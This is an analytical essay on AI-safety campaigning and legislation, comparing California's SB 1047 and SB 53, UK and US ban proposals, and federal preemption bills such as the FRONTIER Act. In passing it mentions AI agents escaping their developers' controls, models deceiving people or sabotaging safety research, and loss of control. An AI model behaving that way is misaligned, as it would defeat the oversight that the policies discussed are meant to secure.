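Ministers changed their tone more than their answer to these calls. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later, the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith asked what the government was doing internationally about superintelligence, and it replied that existing regulators would deal with most AI at the point of use (*Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith and Wood, 2026). But in October, Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

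By 30 November Prime Minister Burnham himself was warning that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI might improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must check developers' work; and AI must serve the public good. Burnham also promised a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and an international agreement called the Manchester Compact.

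He had adopted much of the campaigners' account of the danger but not their remedy. Most of his guardrails are moderate demands, and a company could continue frontier development under all of them. The first guardrail could become much stronger if governments decided that nobody can reliably intervene in a system that improves itself.

Burnham told MPs that he had changed his mind because of the AI Security Institute, other national leaders, and people at the AI companies who had become worried, in an exchange published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute had written to him that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

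The influences cited are mostly insiders and events, so ControlAI cannot claim to have caused the change. But politicians don't always know or say who influenced them, and a prime minister has good reason to cite his own experts instead of a group whose bill he has just rejected. Burnham also praised Sunak for creating the institute in 2023. If the extinction statement helped persuade Sunak to do that, it may have contributed indirectly to a much stronger warning three years later.

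### The American bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building AI data centers. The moratorium could appeal to people who worry about electricity prices, water or jobs, even if they have never thought about superintelligence. It would also slow AI companies that need more computing power, though they could keep training models in the data centers they already have.

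Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed traits that might lead to it, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in a November headline that the ban would criminalise today's AI. A law that forbids only finished superintelligence would come too late, but the more earlier systems it covers, the more existing products it risks banning.

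Neither bill has become law. Before Sanders introduced the ban, Pinsent Masons thought it was unlikely to make progress because it conflicted with the Trump administration's support for AI development and Republicans controlled Congress. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement his priority for the next Congress, while Sanders repeated his call for the full ban in a Senate speech in early December.

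The Alliance for Secure AI, which had fought to preserve the states' power to regulate AI, declined to endorse the ban bill. A moderate group might decline because it thinks the bill is wrong, because the bill has no chance of passing, or because an endorsement would lose it allies. Only the last reason would show that the demand itself damages credibility. The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, are also among the best-known politicians on the American left, and a group that needs Republican votes might hesitate to join them even on a bill it liked.

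A power to switch off dangerous systems has attracted wider support. Ahmed reported in July that members of both parties had backed an AI Kill Switch Act. As with NC12, legislators can support this emergency power without deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence.

### Who lost credibility, and with whom

There is little direct evidence about what policymakers think of radical advocates. Akash told Levin in 2024 that no policymaker had complained to him about radical ideas, but he was relying on informal conversations with 20 to 40 policymakers about the mistakes AI safety advocates make.

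Even if Akash had chosen these policymakers at random, hearing no complaints from 20 people would be consistent with up to about 14% of all policymakers objecting to radical ideas. With 40 people, the figure would be about 7%. Even a minority that small could matter if it included the chair of an important committee. The policymakers were not a random sample, since all of them had agreed to talk to him, and they may have been too polite to call his friends' ideas absurd. He did not publish his questions or their answers, so nobody can check how he interpreted what they said.

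Levin's contrary evidence, that people dismissed the subject with talk of "bombing datacenters", is no better, because he couldn't say how many of them would have listened otherwise. The *Time* article probably did cost Yudkowsky credibility with some of these people, but it did not exclude his organisation, MIRI, from policy discussions. In December 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer invited MIRI's chief executive to a private forum on the worst risks from AI. Members of both houses of Congress have since asked Yudkowsky and Soares for advice on legislation.

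In Britain, ControlAI gained supporters while it talked about extinction, and it kept enough of them to gather more than 70 names in support of a ban. Sobel doesn't seem to have been hurt by his bill either. Six days after he introduced it, a parliamentary committee he chairs published a much more conventional proposal for an AI law and a single regulator (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee had presumably finished most of that work before his bill appeared, so whether colleagues still cooperate with him a year later would be a better test.

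Ministers' views are harder to judge, because they refuse most proposals from backbenchers, whoever makes them. Narayan's remark about doomerism was the closest the British government came to ridicule, and he aimed it at Westminster in general. He and his officials may now give less weight to warnings from moderate groups too. People outside the government might not notice, because an official who has stopped taking a group seriously can leave its emails unanswered.

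Campaigners could measure some of the effects of calling for a ban by recording whether offices that have heard the case for one agree to a second meeting, whether politicians remove their names from statements, and how often opponents of a reporting bill mention the ban when they explain their votes. ControlAI could run a stronger test, because it tries to brief every legislator and cannot reach them all at once. If it chose at random which offices to approach first, a moderate group could then ask every office, including those ControlAI had not yet reached, to support the same transparency law. Comparing support between the two groups of offices would show whether the demand for a ban was hurting or helping the moderates.

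## What the campaigns for state transparency laws show

Two campaigns in California come close to a natural experiment on how strong an AI bill should be. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced frontier AI bills in 2024 and 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, and a year later signed the second, SB 53, which was weaker. Both bills were moderate demands, so comparing them can help someone decide how much to ask for in a similar bill, but it provides little evidence about campaigns for a pause or a ban.

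### The two bills side by side

SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for what their models did. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared the two bills in an analysis for legislators. Under SB 1047, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures against critical harm before training a model. The developer would then have had to assess the model and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. Companies that rent out computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer intended to train such a model.

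SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe what they do. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must follow their framework, but the law sets no standard for what the framework contains.

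| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Liability | Penalties if a model caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety | Penalties for failing to publish or report, or for breaking one's own framework |
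| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut the whole system down | No requirement |
| Audits | An outside auditor checks compliance | No requirement; the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Reporting | Redacted safety records for the public, and full copies for the attorney general on request | A public framework, a public report on each new model, and reports to the state on critical incidents within 15 days |
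| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, a first offence could have brought a fine of about $10 million for the cheapest model covered and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. Under SB 53, even the smallest company with the full set of duties risks no more than 0.2% of its annual revenue per violation. SB 53 did keep some of the older bill, including whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

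### How SB 1047 failed

The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute, an anonymous website. The legislature approved the bill on 28 August, GZERO Media reported. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* describes an amendment that moved oversight of the law to a Board of Frontier Models inside an existing state agency. The governor and legislature would appoint the board's nine members.

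Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety supported SB 1047. When Newsom vetoed it, he sided with most of Silicon Valley and several leading Democrats, according to SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's position as the global centre of AI at "tremendous risk", a prediction that was not tested because of the veto.

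Critics also said the bill would soon be obsolete because nobody could update its threshold to include other measures as the technology developed (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This was at least partly wrong about the final text, which would have let the new board change which models the bill covered by issuing regulations, though not the $100 million figure. Some critics may have had an earlier version in mind.

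In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who thought the state had no role. His first objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. That description is open to dispute because the standards concerned critical harm rather than everyday uses, although a developer would have had to meet them whatever its customers did with the model.

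Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. The message doesn't mention liability, and it contains no objection to shutdown capability or audits. These were the main things Wiener gave up the following year.

### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted outside experts to help the state (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). The academics and policy leaders Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the group. It published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) in June 2025, after Bengio, Miles Brundage and others commented on a draft.

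Under the group's approach, which became known as "trust but verify," companies would disclose how they manage risk, and outsiders would check. The group compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which had known for years that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and users could do so voluntarily. The group also stressed independent evaluation and cautioned against using company size to decide whom to regulate, since a small company can build a powerful model.

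SB 53 was meant to put this into law, but lawmakers cut it back in September 2025. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the requirement that companies publish assessments of the risks from models they use internally, though the state still receives confidential summaries. The Assembly committee says these changes addressed opponents' concerns, while Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The final law was further from the experts' advice on audits and company size than the bill had been.

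One of these late concessions, in the September amendments, limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. That limit is largely why OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which the earlier wording might have covered.

The Senate voted 37 to 0 for SB 53 before these amendments. The Assembly committee approved it 10 to 0 while it still included audits, so at least the committee's members did not need the concessions to vote yes.

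Among the leading AI companies, only Anthropic registered support for SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduces, the company said the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. OpenAI, Google and Meta appear on neither the list of supporters nor the list of opponents, though The Next Web later described SB 53 as a law OpenAI had once fought. Much of the open opposition came from trade associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it.

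The bill's supporters included trade unions, children's charities, the University of California and Redwood Research, where Buck Shlegeris argues for working as a moderate. The Future of Life Institute, known for its 2023 call for a pause, also supported it. Newsom still signed the bill, which is weak evidence against the fear that radicals discredit any bill they endorse, though PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI were not among the supporters.

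### SB 53's first year

The law took effect in January 2026, and the first public dispute over it came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following its own safety framework. As Fortune reported in February, the framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the new model had reached that level of risk and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place.

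OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards applied only when high cybersecurity risk accompanied an ability to act autonomously over long periods, and that it had explained this in the safety report it released with the model. The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. There seems to be no public record since then of a fine or lawsuit under SB 53.

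In this case, disclosure let an outside group compare a company's promise with its conduct and point to a possible fine, which nobody could have done with a purely voluntary framework. But the company had written the promise itself and was the first to interpret it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said the law's minimum was to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and then be honest about it. A company can also change its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

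The number of incidents companies have reported is not public. SB 53 sends the reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services and exempts them from the public records law. The office's first summary to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, as is the attorney general's summary of whistleblower reports. The office will combine and anonymise its figures, so voters may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them. Until the summaries appear, nobody outside government can say whether the reporting system has produced useful information.

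The law may also have covered few models at first. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that outside analysts thought only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded the law's computing threshold, though other large developers would probably cross it soon. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, even though US government testing had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models.

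The main weakness observers point to is the difficulty of checking whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint fits that prediction. LaRoche adds in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) that state laws require companies to report incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence companies must keep. A company could report a dangerous failure on time and still lose the records that would explain it.

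Two think tanks with different politics defend transparency laws. The free-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a large team, calls SB 53 a critical first step because it produces evidence for later policy. The report also calls for better evaluation, fuller incident reports to government and a response to recursive self-improvement. Its contributors know the law well, but not all of them are disinterested. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's working group, has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works at the office that receives the incident reports.

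In its letter of support, Anthropic argued that without SB 53, competition could tempt companies to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, which the law allowed it to do.

### What modesty bought

Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, titled its commentary *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which sums up one reading of the two campaigns. California enacted the narrow bill but not the broad one. Anthropic backed the narrow bill without reservation about its overall approach, and CalChamber went from celebrating a veto to requesting amendments. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

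The votes complicate this account, because legislators supported both bills overwhelmingly and the governor decided the outcome. His written objections to SB 1047 apply at least as well to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold, puts its main duties on fewer companies and takes no more account of how people use a model. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 had also strengthened his point about cheaper models. Perhaps the working group's report satisfied his demand for evidence, or perhaps he cared more about the industry's opposition than his veto message suggested. If the report persuaded him, he might also have signed a law that required audits. ARI noted that he later described SB 53 as doing "a little, not enough", which suggests he may not have insisted on every concession.

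The campaigns may instead show that a modest bill attracts much the same attacks as a strong one. After lawmakers had cut the maximum penalty by 90%, CalChamber and two other trade groups still argued in a letter that a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error" was excessive. They exaggerated the penalty, since $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. In the same letter, they complained that the bill left out small developers, just after lawmakers had raised the revenue threshold.

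The New Republic reported that SB 53 immediately became "a top target" in Washington. Adam Thierer's *Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025) urged Congress that September to adopt a national framework, at a hearing whose title raised the prospect of "Californication". *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* (Frazier and Thierer) warned that costly rules from California and other Democratic states would "derail this technological revolution". People who object to state regulation in principle have little reason to go easier on a weak law. These attacks show that SB 53's modesty did not spare it from opposition, but they did not stop it, so its modesty may still have helped.

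On this second reading, SB 1047 also helped bring about its successor, SB 53. Newsom himself wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers, and he commissioned the working group in response to it. On the day of the veto, the bill's supporters said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) that it had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. The path from the veto to the experts' report and then to SB 53 is well documented, which supports their claim even though campaigners always have a reason to say this after a defeat. But Carnegie Endowment found that state bills after SB 1047 emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly because of the controversy. The failed bill may have helped create demand for a law,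 but also the belief that the law had to be weak.

Several other things changed between the two decisions:

- The experts' report gave Newsom a respectable basis for signing, which he had lacked in 2024.
- His veto message had pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. By September 2025 President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, and some members of Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI, so waiting for Washington was harder to defend.
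- More companies had published safety frameworks, which made it cheaper for them to accept a law that required one.
- The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm, one of the three groups behind the 2024 statement, did not sponsor SB 53. The newer Secure AI Project joined the other two instead.

Any of these could have made the difference, and two bills are too few to separate their effects from the effect of the change in the text.

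Newsom's later conduct suggests that circumstances mattered a great deal. In September 2026, amid alarm over AI agents escaping their developers' controls, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, go beyond SB 1047 in some respects. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models. Under the recommendations, the state could order a shutdown in an emergency, set the safety standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and cap recursive self-improvement (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026).

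The proposals also won over some people who had been cautious about strict rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had argued alongside Winter against heavy regulation for now, but he praised the report as tightly focused on the most important things (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

However, recommending a strong law is easier than signing one, and Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, so Becerra rather than Newsom will probably face the industry's objections. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, has asked Newsom and the legislature not to wait that long.

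## Whether modest rules grow stronger or become a ceiling

SB 53, a modest law, helped lead to Newsom's recommendations for much stronger rules, as people who favour small first steps would hope. But members of Congress have also copied parts of it into federal bills that would stop California from going further, which could turn modest rules into a ceiling.

Levin's ratchet relies mainly on the enforcing office, which gains experience and is easier to expand than to create. A modest law might also grow stronger for other reasons. Legislators may learn alarming facts from the reports that companies file. Once companies have paid for the lawyers and safety staff that the first version required, they have less to lose from an extension and may want their competitors to bear the same cost. Legislators elsewhere can also copy a law that one state has passed.

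A modest law might instead satisfy the demand for stronger rules. Legislators who have spent a year negotiating over AI may want to move on, and voters may believe that the government has dealt with the problem. Both attitudes could change quickly after a disaster. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, is harder to reverse, because a state that changes its mind has to wait until Congress acts or the bar expires. States can still go further if the federal law sets only a floor rather than a ceiling.

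### Lawn signs, carbon taxes and cigarettes

Psychologists call a small-scale version of the ratchet the foot-in-the-door effect. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported that only 17% of the Californian homeowners they asked would put a large, ugly road safety sign on their lawn. Among people who had agreed to display a tiny sign on the same subject about two weeks earlier, 76% said yes.

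Later researchers rarely found such a large effect. Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined fifteen years of these experiments in a 1983 meta-analysis and concluded that the effect was weak at best. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect. A 1984 meta-analysis by James Dillard and colleagues also found only small effects. Jerry Burger argued in a 1999 review that results vary because several processes operate at once. People who have done a small favour may start to see themselves as supporters of the cause, but they may also feel they have done their share if the same person immediately asks for more.

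A legislator who voted for SB 53 may likewise come to see herself as someone who regulates AI. But a legislature's members change over time, and companies hire lobbyists to oppose AI bills, which no one does to oppose a lawn sign. These experiments therefore give advocates little reason to count on a first law leading to a second.

Evidence for the opposite effect comes from climate policy. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether an easy measure, a nudge that would enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out, weakens support for a costlier one, a carbon tax. Across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, participants were less willing to support the tax when the nudge was also on offer. The researchers thought the nudge gave people false hope of a cheap solution. The effect disappeared when they made clear how little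 the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, and this did not make people like the nudge any less.

This suggests that campaigners for a reporting law could, as a precaution, say openly that the law will not do much. However, the participants considered both measures at once, so the experiments don't show whether a law passed last year reduces support for another one now.

Drug regulation in the United States grew roughly as Levin's ratchet would predict. A 1906 law banned false labels but let companies sell medicines without testing them. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. Officials could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. The next year, Congress made companies show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide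 had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad, Congress also required proof that drugs worked. Having an agency already in place helped both times, since its inspectors tracked down most of the elixir and one of its reviewers kept thalidomide from going on sale in America. But the requirement to prove that drugs worked came 56 years after the labeling law, and both of the later laws followed a disaster.

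The first federal law on cigarette warnings, by contrast, blocked stronger rules. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, decided to require packs and advertisements to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer. Congress replaced this with a 1965 law that required only a milder label on packs and barred the commission and the states from requiring health warnings in advertisements until mid-1969. As that date approached, federal regulators again proposed stricter rules. The coming expiry forced Congress to reconsider, and it banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. But the same law also barred states, with no end date, from restricting cigarette advertising for health reasons.

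### The reporting duty that disappeared

The reporting requirement in Biden's executive order, Levin's example of a ratchet, lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports routine.

Some of what Biden's administration started did survive. The order applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and SB 53 and the main federal bill now use the same figure. The administration's AI Safety Institute continues as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Levin was therefore wrong about how long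 the duty would last, but partly right that an office and a precedent are harder to get rid of.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the federal bills from the Canary Institute, draws a similar lesson from two investigating bodies. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 under an executive order, was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. In 2024 it published a thorough investigation of an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems, but in January 2025 its parent department dissolved it by memo while it was investigating another major breach. The transportation board has lasted about sixty years under presidents of both parties, which the essay attributes to Congress having written its duties and funding into law. Two cases can't prove this, but a president plainly can't abolish a body created by statute without Congress.

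### Illinois adds audits

The state laws have survived so far, and one goes further than the others. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, has much the same transparency rules as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it also requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. No earlier state law did this, and California's legislators had removed audits from SB 53 only ten months before. Illinois legislators could start from rules that already applied to companies and add one stronger duty, which fits the argument from precedent. They may also have been reacting to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking ability had alarmed officials that spring.

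The new duty is weaker than it sounds. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that companies will pay their own auditors, who will therefore compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but it gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the audits check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones framework". A company with such a framework could presumably pass an Illinois audit easily, because it has promised so little.

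He does not blame the drafters. He thinks Illinois cannot run a complicated auditing programme for technology companies based in other states, but that the federal government could. If he is right, state laws will stop getting stronger at some point even if nobody blocks them, and advocates who want strong audits will need Congress.

### What Congress offered in exchange for state laws

The first federal attempts at preemption would have put almost nothing in place of the state laws. In the summer of 2025 congressional Republicans proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. By November House leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill (Alvarez 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*), but that attempt also failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing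 his science office to recommend legislation that would displace state laws conflicting with his AI policy (Mitchell 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). He still needed Congress, because a president cannot repeal a state law by order.

The proposals of 2026 offered much more in return.

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
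| Moratorium, summer 2025 | Almost all laws aimed specifically at AI | Essentially nothing |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, and $100 million a year for CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Similar duties, and emergency orders to suspend a model |
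| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the exact scope unpublished | A duty to design against catastrophic risk, and a power to block releases |
| Updated FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | None that are stricter than federal law | Full text not yet published |

State laws probably helped to make the federal duties stricter, because companies that face rules in California, New York and Illinois have a reason to accept federal duties if these replace the state ones. Mythos also mattered. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner, and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wrote that the model's hacking ability had persuaded her to support the bill.

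### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier safety laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), replied that it would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a commission of House Democrats opposed the draft within hours.

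Others who worry about the same dangers wanted to take the deal. Transformer called the draft the "best, most serious AI safety bill yet". Under it, federally licensed auditors would have judged whether a company's precautions were good enough and whether the company followed them. The draft did not clearly force companies to act on the auditors' advice, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would. Anton Leicht argued that the legislation would start building the federal expertise that any serious regulation needs, and that holding out for a better bill from a Democratic Congress would waste time.

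Bullock agreed that the federal half of the draft was the best anyone had proposed, but concluded that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good, partly because of its breadth. The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" AI development and left laws on the use of AI alone, but he expects judges to consider what a state law does as well as how it is worded. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots for children might fall if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

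He worried more about laws that states have not written yet. He sees the existing state laws as a foundation, and expects legislators in 2027, 2028 and 2029 to pass rules that would have been unrealistic in 2026. A three-year bar would have stopped many of them, and he fears it could lock in a 2026 framework indefinitely. "Indefinitely" is too strong if the bar expires, though Congress could renew it, as it did with cigarettes. Even three years could matter. If the draft had become law at the start of 2027, the bar would have lasted until 2030, the latest of the AI Futures Project's median dates for its Automated Coder milestone.

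He also criticised people who rejected the draft outright. Days after its release, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model without due process. He expects officials to keep improvising this way if there is no federal law. He thought a bill that replaced only the states' frontier safety laws with federal versions of the same duties would be "a very reasonable compromise".

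### The FRONTIER Act

The two sponsors moved toward that compromise in seven weeks. On 23 July, they and four colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the parts of the draft about frontier models. The bill would stop states from imposing duties on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws targeted by the restriction.

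In some respects the bill went well beyond those laws. A developer would have 72 hours to report any loss of control over a model, even if no one was hurt, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would last 45 days at first and could then be renewed for 90 days at a time. This makes the bill a staged demand, even though its drafters began with the text of transparency laws.

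But some of the bill's provisions would hold regulation back. The June draft's bar on state laws would have expired after three years, while the summary of the July bill mentions no end date. The new regulator could raise the thresholds that determine which companies the law covers, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. As algorithms improve, a threshold that can only go up will miss a growing number of dangerous models. The Canary Institute's essay proposes that Congress reverse this by letting the regulator lower the computing threshold instead.

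*Congress moves at tech pace* also warns that nothing ties the bar on state laws to the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency rules, for instance on free speech grounds, the bar could survive and leave no rules at either level. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill establishes the new regulator's post in a single line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the regulator. The bill provides no budget for the office, although developers would pay fees to cover the cost of a public register. The office might therefore have few of the staff that Levin's ratchet depends on.

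ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of a whistleblower channel. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors argued that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. There isn't much of a patchwork yet, because the three states' transparency rules are nearly identical. The argument is mainly about future differences between states, including the stricter laws that safety advocates hope to see.

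One of the bill's supporters, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called it "only the first step". A month later he was trying to add rules on containing models and asking for a committee vote in September, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* reports (Kelley, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the bill was still in committee by September. The bill therefore drew attempts to strengthen it while Congress was considering it. It is much less certain that Congress would keep strengthening it after it became law, because companies would already have the national standard they wanted and less reason to bargain.

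### A stronger Senate draft, and a floor in the House

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the commerce committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the draft would legally require companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

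If the reported terms are accurate, this ceiling would be far higher than anything a state has enacted. Advocates who have spent two years winning transparency laws might gladly trade them for a federal power to block dangerous models. But they would then depend on federal officials to use that power, and a state that thought an administration too lenient could not set its own rules. The senators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could check how many state laws the deal would override.

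Trahan has since moved in the other direction on preemption. On 19 November she released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported. The update makes the federal rules a floor instead of a ceiling, so states could pass stricter ones. This meets the main objection ARI and others had raised since June.

A floor may also make the bill harder to pass. Obernolte accepted audits and reporting duties as part of a deal that limited the states. Companies that support a national standard want one set of rules instead of four, and a floor would add federal duties to the state ones. Every unfinished bill expires in January, so its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress. Even with Democrats in control of both houses, they will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. They will also need Republican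 help to end a Senate filibuster. Trump has wanted to displace state AI laws since at least 2025, so he could demand a ceiling in return for signing.

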